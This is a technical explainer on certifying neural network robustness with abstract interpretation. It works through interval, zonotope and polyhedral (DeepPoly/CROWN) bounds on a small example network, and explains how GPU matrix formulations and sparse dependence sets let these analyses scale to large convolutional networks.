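# Abstract interpretation of neural networks on GPUs: differentiable matrix formulations for certifying large networks

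## How abstract interpretation certifies a neural network

Abstract interpretation is a method for proving facts about a program without running it on every possible input. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977 for ordinary software. Each step operates on a description of a set of values instead of a single value, and the final description covers every output the program could produce. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with a very simple function, which adds 1 to its input. If the input is any number from 0 to 10, the output is any number from 1 to 11. Two additions, one at each end of the range, are enough to find the range of outputs for infinitely many inputs.

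A trained neural network is a program that chains together weighted sums and a few simple nonlinear functions, typically without loops. Since about 2018, researchers have used abstract interpretation to certify such networks, which means proving that a stated property holds for every input in a given region. Certification is needed because networks can be brittle. An image classifier that does well on test pictures may change its answer when a picture gets slightly darker or a single pixel changes, and testing finds such cases only one at a time. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), who introduced the analyser DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, point out that exhaustive testing is infeasible. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ images to test.

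### The certification problem

A network consists of successive layers of neurons, and each neuron holds one number. An affine layer computes each neuron as a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons plus a constant. Convolutional layers, the usual kind in image networks, are affine layers in which each neuron sums over a small window of the previous layer and all windows share the same weights. An activation function between affine layers acts on each neuron separately. The most common one in this field is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, h), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.

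*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) defines a certification problem by a network N, an input region X and an output property ψ, the set of outputs the user permits. The task is to prove that N(X) ⊆ ψ, meaning that every input in X leads to a permitted output.

For image classifiers, the region is usually an L-infinity ball around an image x₀. For a small number ε, the ball contains every image in which each pixel differs from the same pixel of x₀ by at most ε. Pixels can vary independently, so the ball is a box with one interval of width 2ε per pixel. The output property is that the correct label t keeps the highest score, or N(x)ₜ − N(x)ⱼ > 0 for every other label j. Researchers call this local robustness. A proof of it covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so papers usually report the share of test images for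 which the proof succeeds.

Computing N(X) exactly is infeasible for all but small networks. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, that the robustness question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. An abstract interpreter therefore computes a larger set that contains N(X) and is easier to describe. For each layer it needs an abstract transformer, a rule that turns a description of the layer's inputs into a description of its outputs. The transformer is sound if, for every point the input description covers, the output description covers the layer's actual output. Sound transformers stay sound when chained, so the final description covers all of N(X). If that description fits inside ψ, the property is proved.

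A final description that lies inside ψ proves the property, but one that extends outside ψ is inconclusive. Some real input may break the property, or the part outside ψ may contain only outputs that the approximation added and the network never produces. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, the paper by Singh, Gehr and colleagues behind the analyser DeepZ, lists both possibilities, and the bounds alone do not show which is true.

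An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" even when the property is true. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the property or finds a counterexample, often by splitting the problem into smaller ones and running an incomplete verifier on each (branch and bound). Incomplete verifiers are also still used on their own. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal example, the entrant SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample, then tries two methods of computing bounds, and reports "unknown" if none of these gives an answer.

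### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network is a piece of the one with which Singh and colleagues introduced DeepPoly:

- x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, each anywhere in [−1, 1]
- h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂
- r₁ = max(0, h₁) and r₂ = max(0, h₂)
- y = r₁ + r₂

Let the property be y ≤ 3.5. It holds, because the true maximum of y on this region is 2. The sum max(0, h₁) + max(0, h₂) equals the largest of 0, h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂. Here those are 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁. None of them exceeds 2 on the region, and the sum equals 2 at the input (1, 0).

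The cheapest way to attempt a proof is the interval domain, which stores two numbers per neuron, a lower and an upper bound. Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes these forward through the network. In a weighted sum, a positive weight carries lower bounds to lower bounds, and a negative weight swaps the two ends. A ReLU acts on each end separately. On the example:

- h₁ lies in [−1 − 1, 1 + 1] = [−2, 2], and h₂ lies in [−1 − 1, 1 + 1] = [−2, 2]
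- r₁ and r₂ each lie in [0, 2]
- y lies in [0 + 0, 2 + 2] = [0, 4]

The proof fails because 4 is more than 3.5. Every interval up to r₁ and r₂ is as tight as possible, but the last addition makes the bound too loose. Only the input (1, 1) gives r₁ = 2, and only (1, −1) gives r₂ = 2, yet IBP adds the two maxima as though one input could reach both. The interval domain is called non-relational because separate intervals don't record that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x₁ and x₂.

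The property y ≤ 1.5, by contrast, is false, as (1, 0) shows. IBP again gives [0, 4] and the verifier again returns "unknown", so a user who saw only that result could not tell the false property from the true one.

The analysis can also lose the relation between neurons when it compares output scores. In the full DeepPoly example, the two scores are y + b + 1 and b, where y is never negative and b is another neuron between 0 and 2. Bounding each score separately cannot prove that the first is always higher, because its minimum is 1 and the second's maximum is 2. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels b and leaves y + 1, which is at least 1. Singh and colleagues therefore add the difference between two scores as an extra neuron and bound that neuron directly.

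### Bounding a ReLU with two lines

Richer domains keep some of the relations that intervals drop. They handle affine layers easily, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. They must approximate the ReLU, and how much precision they lose depends on the bounds l ≤ h ≤ u that the analysis already has for its input h.

If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on and r = h. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and r = 0. Both cases are exact, and such a ReLU is called stable. If l < 0 < u, it is unstable: the graph of max(0, h) has a kink inside the range, and no single linear expression matches it. The standard remedy is to trap the graph between two lines:

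λh ≤ max(0, h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), for any λ between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). It is sound because the graph bends upwards, so it never rises above the line between these points. The lower line passes through the origin with slope λ. It is sound for any λ in [0, 1], because λh ≤ 0 when h is negative and λh ≤ h when h is positive. DeepPoly uses either slope 0 or slope 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. This is 0 when u ≤ −l and 1 otherwise.

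In the example, both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2. The upper line is h/2 + 1. The two candidate lower lines give equal areas, and DeepPoly uses 0, so 0 ≤ r ≤ h/2 + 1. The upper line is loosest at the kink, where the ReLU's value is 0 and the line's value is −ul/(u − l), here 1. This gap shrinks as l and u tighten, and it vanishes if they become tight enough to make the ReLU stable. Loose bounds in early layers therefore reduce precision both directly and by loosening the lines in later layers.

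Keeping both lower lines, 0 and h, would give the tightest convex shape, but the number of bounds grows exponentially as neurons are summed. If r₁ and r₂ each have two lower bounds, y has four, and a sum of p such neurons has 2ᵖ. For similar reasons, the general polyhedra domain used in older program analysers, which allows any number of linear constraints, becomes impractical on networks.

### Zonotopes and polyhedral bounds

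A zonotope describes each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise variables, c₀ + c₁ε₁ + c₂ε₂ + …, where each ε lies between −1 and 1. The neuron's bounds are therefore c₀ ± (|c₁| + |c₂| + …). All neurons share the same noise variables, so the zonotope can capture relations between them. Albarghouthi illustrates this with a network that adds x to −x. For x in [0, 1], intervals give an output range of [−1, 1], while the zonotope's coefficients cancel and give 0.

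An L-infinity ball fits this format exactly, with one noise variable per pixel, and affine layers are exact as well. For an unstable ReLU, DeepZ uses two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), the choice with the smallest area, and adds a fresh noise variable to cover the strip between them. On the example, with x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, the slope is ½ and the calculation runs:

- h₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and h₂ = ε₁ − ε₂
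- r₁ = ½h₁ + ½ + ½ε₃ and r₂ = ½h₂ + ½ + ½ε₄
- y = 1 + ε₁ + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄

The variable ε₂ cancels, and y lies in [−1, 3], which proves y ≤ 3.5. The lower bound of −1 is looser than the 0 that plain intervals gave, because the strip includes negative values, which a ReLU cannot output. The interval domain takes less computation but can still give the tighter bound at one end of the range, so an analyser that runs both domains can keep the better bound at each end.

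Each neuron must store a coefficient for every noise variable. There is one noise variable for each pixel that may change, and each unstable ReLU adds another. Singh and colleagues found that DeepZ slowed down as ε increased, because a larger ball makes more ReLUs unstable.

The third domain, the polyhedral bounds of DeepPoly and the closely related CROWN, stores two numbers, l and u, for each neuron, along with two linear expressions in earlier neurons, one that lies below the neuron's value and one that lies above it. For a neuron in an affine layer, both expressions are the weighted sum that defines it. For an unstable ReLU, they are the two lines, which need not be parallel.

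In the example, the stored bounds are r₁ ≤ h₁/2 + 1, r₂ ≤ h₂/2 + 1 and y ≤ r₁ + r₂. Substituting 2 for r₁ and r₂ would give y ≤ 4 again. Backsubstitution instead rewrites the bound on y in terms of earlier and earlier layers until only x₁ and x₂ remain. This gives y ≤ 3, so the range becomes [0, 3]. In theory, neither relational domain is always more precise, since each can describe sets that the other cannot, but Singh and colleagues report in their survey that polyhedral bounds are often more precise in practice. They also name backsubstitution as the most computationally demanding operation in the analysis.

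### GPUs, and what counts as a large network

The speed of these calculations depends heavily on the hardware. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its GPU programming guide compares CPUs with GPUs. A CPU runs a few tens of instruction sequences at once, each as quickly as possible, and uses much of its chip area for caching and controlling the order of instructions. A GPU runs thousands at once, each more slowly, and uses more of its area for arithmetic. It therefore works well for applying the same operation to every entry of a large dense array, as in matrix multiplication, and poorly when the choice of the next operation depends on the last result. IBP suits a GPU almost as well as running the network does. Polyhedral bounds need more rearranging, but the field has largely moved to GPUs, and ten of the thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition ran on machines with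 them.

A claim that a method handles "large" networks can refer to the number of pixels, neurons or layers, and the number of weights is a poor guide to any of them. In the same competition, one aerospace benchmark had 1.8 million weights and 1.2 million inputs, while another benchmark had networks of up to 67 million weights and just 2 inputs. The image classifier VGG-16 has 138 million weights, about 150,000 inputs and, by the count of Singh and colleagues, 13.6 million neurons. ResNet50 has far fewer neurons, 2.94 million, but is about three times as deep. Each kind of size adds to the work of a polyhedral analysis in a different way. The analysis uses coefficient matrices with a row for each neuron under analysis and a column for each neuron of an earlier layer, so an input with many pixels makes them wide and a layer with many neurons makes them tall. Extra layers add multiplications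 that must happen one after another, so a GPU's thousands of parallel threads are of little help with added depth.

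## Why early analysers ran on CPUs, and how matrix products moved them to GPUs

The first abstract interpreters for neural networks ran on CPUs, although the networks themselves usually ran on GPUs. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) presented AI2, the earliest one that could handle convolutional networks. They wrote it in the D programming language on top of Apron, a library of abstract domains for ordinary programs, and ran it on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and 512 GB of memory. DeepZ and DeepPoly followed within about a year. Both had a front end in Python and abstract transformers built on ELINA, another CPU library. Singh and colleagues tested them on convolutional networks using a 14-core Xeon machine, also with 512 GB of memory.

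### Rules for one neuron at a time

Apron offers the same few operations for every domain. An analyser can pass a set through a weighted sum, intersect it with a linear constraint (a meet), or merge two sets into one that covers both (a join). Gehr and colleagues built AI2's ReLU rule from these operations. For each neuron, AI2 splits the set by the sign of the ReLU's input h. It keeps the neuron's value where h ≥ 0, sets it to 0 where h < 0, and joins the two pieces. On the small example network, AI2 would split on h₁, join the pieces, then split the result on h₂. A layer of 1,000 neurons needs 1,000 such steps in sequence, because each step starts from the set the previous one produced.

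That leaves little work that a GPU's threads can do in parallel. Singh and colleagues wrote in the DeepPoly paper that AI2's transformers "cannot be efficiently parallelized", and they ran all the analysers on a single thread when comparing them with AI2. AI2's more precise settings are even less regular. They keep up to N zonotopes instead of joining them immediately, and whenever the number exceeds N, the program merges the two whose bounding boxes have the closest centres. The next operation therefore depends on values the program has just computed.

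Interval analysis would have been much easier to run in parallel, but it proved too few properties. On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, Gehr and colleagues proved 11 of 60 brightness properties with the interval domain and 43 with the zonotope domain. Apron let them make such comparisons by swapping one domain for another, which was very useful when nobody knew which domain suited neural networks. They left out the general polyhedra domain because it took several days even on their smallest networks.

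DeepZ removed most of the sequential work. Its ReLU rule is what Singh and colleagues call pointwise, meaning that it changes only the expression of the neuron it is applied to. The rule takes time proportional to the number of noise variables, and a program can apply it to all the neurons of a layer at once. DeepPoly's rules are also pointwise, and its 2019 paper noted that they would run in parallel on GPUs as well as CPUs. The same paper mentions a training system, DiffAI, that had used pointwise zonotope rules on GPUs since 2018. By then the logic of the analysis no longer required a CPU, but memory and the way the programs stored and rounded their numbers still favoured one.

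### Sparse lists, directed rounding and memory

Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) describe in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* how DeepPoly had to change to run on GPUs. They released their GPU version, GPUPoly, as part of ERAN, the toolkit that also contains the CPU version. The CPU version stores the polyhedral bounds of convolutional layers as lists of pairs, each a neuron's index and its coefficient. This saves a lot of space because a neuron with a 3 × 3 window over 32 channels has only 288 non-zero coefficients, even if the previous layer has many thousands of neurons.

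Such lists suit a CPU core, which can process them one at a time. A GPU is fast when neighbouring threads carry out the same instruction on neighbouring memory addresses, a style of execution called SIMD (single instruction, multiple data). With index lists, the threads fetch numbers from scattered addresses, and threads with short lists wait for those with long ones. Müller and colleagues also point out that in all convolutions the non-zero coefficients of a neuron form a solid block, a regularity the lists don't exploit. GPUPoly stores those blocks as small dense matrices.

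Rounding was another obstacle. Computers store most real numbers only approximately, so a computed upper bound may be slightly below the true one. To prevent this, DeepZ and DeepPoly replace each coefficient with a tiny interval, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up. They also allow for the fact that floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. A GPU can round in a chosen direction, but the standard matrix multiplication libraries, known as BLAS, don't let programmers choose it. Müller and colleagues therefore had to write their own multiply-and-add step and fit it into Cutlass, a set of NVIDIA templates for dividing large products into tiles. They report that protecting against rounding errors in this way doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. Developers who give up this guarantee can use an ordinary deep-learning framework such as PyTorch,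 and several have done so.

GPU memory was also small. Müller and colleagues tested GPUPoly on a machine with 512 GB of main memory and a Tesla V100 GPU with 16 GB. A dense coefficient matrix between two layers of 30,000 neurons each has 900 million entries, which take up 7.2 GB in double precision. Storing each entry as an interval doubles that to 14.4 GB, which nearly fills the GPU's memory before the program has stored any multiplication results.

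Chen, Marussy and colleagues wrote in *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation with Polyhedra* (2024) that most abstract interpretation methods run on CPUs. This fairly describes the older analysers, but GPUPoly had been available for three years by then. The obstacles to using GPUs were mostly engineering choices that had made sense for the hardware and libraries available at the time. To remove them, developers had to write each abstract transformer as a product of dense matrices.

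### Intervals and zonotopes as matrix products

An analyser can store an interval as a centre c and a radius ρ, so that the neuron lies between c − ρ and c + ρ. In a weighted sum, the centre behaves like an ordinary input. An input that can move by ρ in either direction moves the sum by up to |w|ρ, whether its weight w is positive or negative. For a whole layer with weight matrix W and constants b, this gives

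c′ = Wc + b and ρ′ = |W|ρ,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute value takes care of negative weights, so no thread has to test a sign and choose between two formulas.

In the example, W has the rows [1 1] and [1 −1]. The inputs have centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1), so h₁ and h₂ each have centre 0 and radius 2. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each interval gives [0, 2], which has centre 1 and radius 1. The output weights [1 1] then give centre 2 and radius 2, which is the range [0, 4] again. The analysis takes two matrix–vector products per layer, while running the network takes one. To analyse a thousand images together, the program puts their centres in the columns of one matrix and their radii in the columns of another, and still needs only two matrix products per layer.

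A zonotope needs a matrix from the start. Gehr and colleagues define it as a matrix times a vector of noise variables plus a centre, here c + Gε. The matrix G has a row for each neuron and a column for each noise variable. Passing it through an affine layer gives

W(c + Gε) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)ε,

so the new coefficients are simply WG. At a ReLU layer, the program multiplies each row of G by that neuron's slope and appends a column for every unstable neuron. In the example, G starts as W itself, both slopes are ½, and each new noise variable has coefficient ½. The rows for r₁ and r₂ become [½ ½ ½ 0] and [½ −½ 0 ½], both with centre ½. Multiplying by [1 1] adds the rows and gives [1 0 ½ ½] around the centre 1. The absolute values sum to 2, so y lies in [−1, 3], as in the calculation by hand.

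IBP keeps only the sum of absolute values in each row of G, so by the last step it no longer has the two entries that cancel to give the zero in [1 0 ½ ½].

Berthelot, Ioualalen and Martel (2025), in *Accelerating the Static Analysis of Neural Networks by Batch Representation*, apply this idea to affine forms, the expressions that make up a zonotope. Their method uses deep-learning frameworks such as PyTorch to process the abstract values in batches instead of one by one. It also relies on the linear independence of the noise variables, which helps because W acts on each column of G separately. A column holds one number per neuron, as an ordinary input to the layer does, so the framework can treat a thousand columns like a batch of a thousand images. The layer adds the constants b only to the centre.

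### Backsubstitution as a matrix product

Polyhedral bounds take more work because the analysis must choose between two lines at every unstable ReLU, and the choice depends on the sign of a coefficient. The DeepPoly paper gives the rule for one coefficient at a time. In an upper bound, a positive coefficient multiplies the neuron's upper bound, and a negative coefficient multiplies its lower bound. The rule separates the two cases with max(0, w) and min(w, 0), which can also be applied to every entry of a matrix at once.

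Suppose the bounds under analysis have the form Mr + m, where r holds the outputs of a ReLU layer, M is the coefficient matrix and m holds the constants. Let M⁺ be M with its negative entries set to 0, and M⁻ be M with its positive entries set to 0, so that M = M⁺ + M⁻. Three more quantities describe the lines around the ReLUs. D is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of the upper lines, t is a vector with the heights at which those lines cross zero, and Λ is a diagonal matrix with the relaxation slopes of the lower lines. Then

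Mr + m ≤ M⁺(Dh + t) + M⁻Λh + m.

The ReLU inputs h come from an affine layer, h = Wx + b. Inserting this gives a bound over the layer before, with coefficients and constants

M′ = (M⁺D + M⁻Λ)W,
m′ = m + M⁺t + (M⁺D + M⁻Λ)b.

For a lower bound, D and Λ swap places and M⁻ multiplies t. Müller and colleagues omit the ReLU layers from their derivation and write each step as a product of M with the next layer's matrix. This omission matters little, because multiplying by a diagonal matrix only rescales columns, and the multiplication by W accounts for nearly all of the computation.

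The three cases of the ReLU rule can also be written as one set of formulas. With u⁺ = max(u, 0) and l⁻ = min(l, 0), the upper slope is u⁺/(u⁺ − l⁻) in every case. It equals 1 for a ReLU that is always on, 0 for one that is always off, and u/(u − l) for an unstable one. The height t is −l⁻ times that slope, which is 0 for both kinds of stable ReLU. The lower slope is 1 if u is greater than −l and 0 otherwise, which is also correct for stable ReLUs. Every thread can therefore run the same few instructions whichever case applies to its neuron, except that the program has to avoid dividing zero by zero when l = u = 0.

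In the example, y = r₁ + r₂ has the coefficient row [1 1]. The full DeepPoly network has a second neuron in the same layer, z = r₁ − r₂, with the row [1 −1]. Stacking the two rows bounds both neurons in one pass. All upper slopes are ½, all heights are 1 and all lower slopes are 0, so the calculation runs:

- for y, [1 1] times diag(½, ½) is [½ ½], and multiplying by W gives [1 0]. The constant is 1 + 1 = 2, so y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3
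- for z, the positive coefficient uses the slope ½ and the negative one the slope 0, which gives [½ 0]. Multiplying by W gives [½ ½] and the constant is 1, so z ≤ ½x₁ + ½x₂ + 1 ≤ 2

The bound of 3 proves y ≤ 3.5. The bound on z is exact, because the input (1, 1) gives z = 2. In the last step of each line, the program replaces the inputs with numbers. For a box with centre c and radius ρ, the largest possible value is M′c + |M′|ρ + m′, the same formula as for intervals.

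An analyser can also substitute numeric bounds before it reaches the inputs. GPUPoly computes a candidate bound at each layer on the way back and keeps the smallest. For y, the candidates are 4 at r₁ and r₂, 4 at h₁ and h₂, and 3 at the inputs, because x₂ cancels in the last step. Singh and colleagues suggest stopping early to trade precision for speed, but in this network the proof would fail if the analyser stopped even one layer short.

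Only the last step depends on the shape of the input region. Chen and colleagues study networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation database. Each node's features are 0 or 1, and an adversary may flip some of them, up to a limit for each node and a limit for the whole graph. They compute a coefficient row for the difference between two label scores in much the same way. Then, instead of using the formula for a box, they pick the allowed flips that lower the difference most. In their small example, the difference is half the sum of two features that are both 1. One flip can lower it from 1 to 0.5, which is still positive, so the label is safe.

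### Convolutions run backwards

A convolutional layer is an affine layer whose weight matrix is mostly zeros. Gehr and colleagues write out this matrix for a 4 × 4 image and a 2 × 2 filter. The filter fits in nine positions, so the matrix has nine rows of sixteen entries, and only four entries in each row can be nonzero. The share of zeros is far higher for real images, so building the matrix and multiplying by it would waste most of the memory and arithmetic.

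In a forward pass, a convolution computes each output neuron as a weighted sum over its window. Backsubstitution spreads the coefficient on an output neuron back over that window, multiplied by the filter weights, and adds the contributions where windows overlap. This is called a transposed convolution. For example, the filter in the AI2 paper has 1 and 0 in its top row and −1 and 2 in its bottom row. Suppose a bound contains the sum of the first two output neurons before their ReLUs. Their windows overlap in one column of two pixels. The upper pixel gets 0 from the first window and 1 from the second, and the lower one gets 2 and −1, so both end up with coefficient 1.

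Müller and colleagues describe their algorithm for convolutional layers as a separate transposed convolution for each row of M. Deep-learning frameworks include this operation because training convolutional networks requires it. GPUPoly uses its own version, partly to handle rounding and partly to restrict each row to the block of neurons that can influence it.

### What "reversible" means

Chen and colleagues describe their abstract operators as "reversible and differentiable matrix operations", and they explain the first adjective briefly. An analysis can start at the last layer and keep substituting until only input features remain. Müller and colleagues call the same movement backsubstitution. In either case the operator is the weight matrix, which a program can use in two ways. Multiplying a column of neuron values by W carries the values forward. Multiplying a row of coefficients by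 W from the other side, or equivalently multiplying the coefficients as a column by the transpose of W, carries the coefficients back. If m is a row of coefficients and x a column of values, then

m(Wx) = (mW)x,

and the two orders give the same number.

The order still affects the amount of computation. A node's label depends on its neighbours, then on their neighbours, and so on for as many steps as the network has graph layers, so Chen and colleagues work backwards from the node in question. The program brings in a neighbour's features only when a coefficient reaches them, and it never processes the rest of the graph.

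The order can also change the precision when the network has ReLUs. Chen and colleagues write their operators in forward form, with the bounds of every neuron expressed directly over the inputs. Suppose a later layer of the example network computes s = y − z, which is always 2r₂. A forward analysis already has the upper bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 and the lower bound z ≥ −½x₁ + ½x₂ − 1. Subtracting them gives s ≤ 1½x₁ − ½x₂ + 3, which can reach 5. A backward analysis first multiplies the row [1 −1] by the matrix of the layer that computes y and z, which gives [0 2]. The neuron r₁ cancels before the analysis approximates it, and the remaining steps give s ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 2, which is at most 4, the true maximum of s.

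Multiplying by the transpose does not invert the network. An inverse would take an output value and return the input that produced it, whereas a layer's transpose takes the coefficients of a linear expression in the layer's outputs and returns the coefficients for its inputs. The two differ even in the first layer of the example, which has an inverse: its matrix W is its own transpose, but its inverse is ½W. The full network has no inverse, because the ReLUs map many inputs to the same output. Every input with x₁ ≤ −|x₂|, a quarter of the input square, makes both h₁ and h₂ negative or zero, so r₁ = r₂ = 0 and y = 0.

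The nearest thing to an inverse is the preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. In the example, the preimage of y ≥ 1.5 lies within x₁ ≥ 0.5. The backsubstituted bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 gives only the looser condition x₁ ≥ −0.5. INVPROP, a method designed for this problem that also runs on GPUs, starts from linear constraints on the outputs and computes a region containing every input that can satisfy them. It uses those constraints to tighten the bounds on the neurons in between. Ordinary backsubstitution starts from a region of inputs and bounds the values the network can produce there, without using any output constraint. Like any method based on relaxed ReLUs, INVPROP may return a region larger than the true preimage.

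### Gradients through the analysis

Every bound in these formulas is a function of the network's weights, and its gradient describes how the bound changes when the weights change slightly. The formulas contain sums, products, absolute values, maxima, minima and the ratio u/(u − l). Sums and products are differentiable everywhere, the ratio is differentiable wherever l < 0 < u, and absolute values, maxima and minima are differentiable except at kinks, where they switch from one straight piece to another. The bound is therefore differentiable almost everywhere, meaning that the exceptional weights form a set of zero volume. If a developer writes the analysis in a framework such as PyTorch, the framework computes the gradient automatically. Chen and colleagues train networks using differentiable operations of this kind.

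The upper bound in the example has a kink at the current output weight on r₂. If we replace that weight with a variable v, so that y = r₁ + vr₂, backsubstitution gives an upper bound of 2 + v for v between 0 and 1, and 1 + 2v for v above 1. Both formulas give 3 at v = 1, but the slope changes there from 1 to 2 because the coefficient of x₂ passes through zero. A framework will return some slope in that range, and training can continue.

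DeepPoly's choice of lower line causes a worse kind of exception. The relaxation slope jumps from 0 to 1 when u becomes greater than −l, and the bound can jump with it. In the example, u equals −l exactly, so the slope is 0 and the lower bound on y is 0. Adding a tiny positive constant to both ReLU inputs would switch the slope to 1, and backsubstitution would then give y ≥ 2x₁ plus a tiny amount, which is about −2 at worst. An analyser that separately records that a ReLU's output is never negative would still recover the bound of 0. Without that record, an arbitrarily small change in the network would change the bound by about 2, and the gradient on either side would not reflect the jump. Keeping the slope fixed, or treating it as a separate variable, avoids this.

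Getting both gradients and directed rounding takes extra work. PyTorch supplies gradients for its own operations, but these round to the nearest floating-point number. GPUPoly rounds safely, but it does so in custom code written in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs, and such code has no gradients unless somebody writes them. Müller and colleagues mention robust training as a possible future use of their analyser, whereas the PyTorch implementations were already used for it.

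Backsubstitution resembles backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients. Both start at an output and multiply by one weight matrix after another on the way back to the inputs. They differ in the diagonal matrix they use at each ReLU layer. Backpropagation works at a single input and uses 1 for every ReLU that is on at that input and 0 for every ReLU that is off. At (1, 0) both ReLUs in the example are on, so it computes [1 1]W = [2 0], and y equals 2x₁ near that input. Backsubstitution needs a result that holds on the whole square, so it uses the slopes ½ and ½, gets [1 0], and adds the constant 2 to account for the error. If every ReLU in a region is stable, the two algorithms compute the same coefficients.

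Müller and colleagues call backpropagation and backsubstitution "fundamentally different", though they differ more in workload than in algebra. Backpropagation starts from one number, the loss that training tries to reduce. DeepPoly starts a separate backsubstitution from every neuron of every layer that feeds a ReLU, because it needs each neuron's l and u before it can draw the lines that bound the ReLU. Intermediate layers of convolutional networks often have orders of magnitude more neurons than the last layer, so the matrices in backsubstitution are much larger than anything backpropagation passes between layers. Training through the analysis runs backpropagation through every step of the backsubstitution.

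### The cost of a full analysis

Take a network with n affine layers of at most N neurons each. Backsubstituting all the neurons of one layer through one earlier affine layer means multiplying two N × N matrices, which takes about N³ multiplications by the usual method. The ReLU layers add only about N² each. The neurons of layer ℓ have to pass through up to ℓ earlier layers, at a cost of order ℓN³, and adding this up over all layers gives the figure that Müller and colleagues state,

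O(n²N³).

Doubling the depth multiplies the work by four, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. This is consistent with the DeepPoly paper's estimate of O(N²n) per neuron, since there are up to nN neurons to bound.

A network with 500 inputs and six layers of 500 neurons is small by current standards. Running it once takes 6 × 500², or 1.5 million, multiplications, and IBP takes 3 million. A full polyhedral analysis needs 15 products of 500 × 500 matrices for the upper bounds, because the second layer's bounds pass back through one earlier layer, the third's through two, and so on up to five for the sixth. That is about 1.9 billion multiplications, and the lower bounds take as many again. A GPU performs the same number of multiplications, spread over many threads.

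The formula describes the worst case for dense layers. Convolutions need far fewer multiplications, and GPUPoly also drops a neuron's row as soon as it establishes that the ReLU after it is stable. Carrying the coefficients forward over the inputs takes only O(nN³) operations but gives the looser bounds seen for s.

Most of the computation goes into bounding the intermediate layers. In a network with ten labels, proving robustness takes nine score differences, and passing a nine-row matrix through six layers of 500 neurons takes about 13.5 million multiplications. That is less than a hundredth of the multiplications needed for the upper bounds alone. The analyser can benefit from this difference only if it can get l and u for the intermediate neurons with fewer operations.

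## How sparse structure makes large inputs fit in GPU memory

A GPU can multiply coefficient matrices only if they fit in its memory, and the dense matrices for ordinary photographs do not. The image classifier ResNet50 takes images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, or 150,528 inputs. Its first layer has 64 channels of 112 × 112 neurons, or 802,816 neurons. A dense matrix with a row for each of these neurons and a column for each input has about 1.2 × 10¹¹ entries. At 4 bytes per entry, it takes up 483 GB, six times the memory of an 80 GB GPU.

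Almost all of those entries are zero because the layer's filters cover 7 × 7 pixels, so each neuron depends on only 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 inputs. Storing just those coefficients takes about 118 million numbers, or 472 MB, which is 1,024 times less than storing every entry.

The gap between dense and sparse memory use widens as images grow. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) gives CROWN's memory use as the largest product of two layers' neuron counts. Doubling the height and width of the image multiplies both counts by four, so the dense matrix becomes 16 times larger. A neuron with a 7 × 7 filter still depends on 147 inputs, so the sparse matrix grows only fourfold.

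The 472 MB covers only one set of bounds for one image. Lower and upper bounds have separate coefficients, and GPUPoly doubles the memory again by storing each coefficient as an interval. After a bound passes through a ReLU layer, its coefficients also depend on slopes that differ between images, so analysing 100 images together would take 47 GB for the upper bounds alone.

### Dependence sets

Müller and colleagues built GPUPoly around what they call dependence sets. The first dependence set of a neuron in a convolutional layer is its window in the previous layer. The second is the union of the windows of the first set's neurons, and so on back to the pixels. After m steps of backsubstitution, only neurons in the m-th set can have non-zero coefficients.

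In a convolutional network each of these sets is a solid block, made up of a square of positions with every channel at each position. The program therefore needs only the square's width and the location of one corner. Let W be the width of the square at one layer (not a weight matrix here), f the width of the filter, and s the stride, the number of positions the window moves from one neuron to the next. One layer further back, the width is

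W′ = (W − 1)s + f.

The first neuron's window has width f, and each of the other W − 1 neurons along the side extends the square by s. The calculation starts from a single neuron, with W = 1. To find the square's corner, the program multiplies the neuron's position by the product of all the strides passed so far and corrects for any zero padding.

Müller and colleagues illustrate this with three layers, each with two channels. From last to first, the layers have 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 positions. The filters between them are 3 × 3 and then 2 × 2, both with stride 1, so a neuron in the last layer depends on a 3 × 3 region of the middle layer and a 4 × 4 region of the first. A bound on that neuron has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 coefficients over the middle layer, where a dense row would have 50, and 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 over the first layer, where a dense row would have 72.

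The second of these steps illustrates the convolution algorithm. GPUPoly goes through the nine positions of the 3 × 3 square and, at each one, through the four entries of the 2 × 2 filter. Along one side, position p and filter entry i lead to position ps + i in the earlier layer. There, GPUPoly multiplies the current coefficients by the filter weights, sums over the current layer's channels, and adds the result to the coefficient of each channel of the earlier layer. This takes 9 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 144 multiplications per row, while multiplying the dense row by the dense matrix would take 50 × 72 = 3,600.

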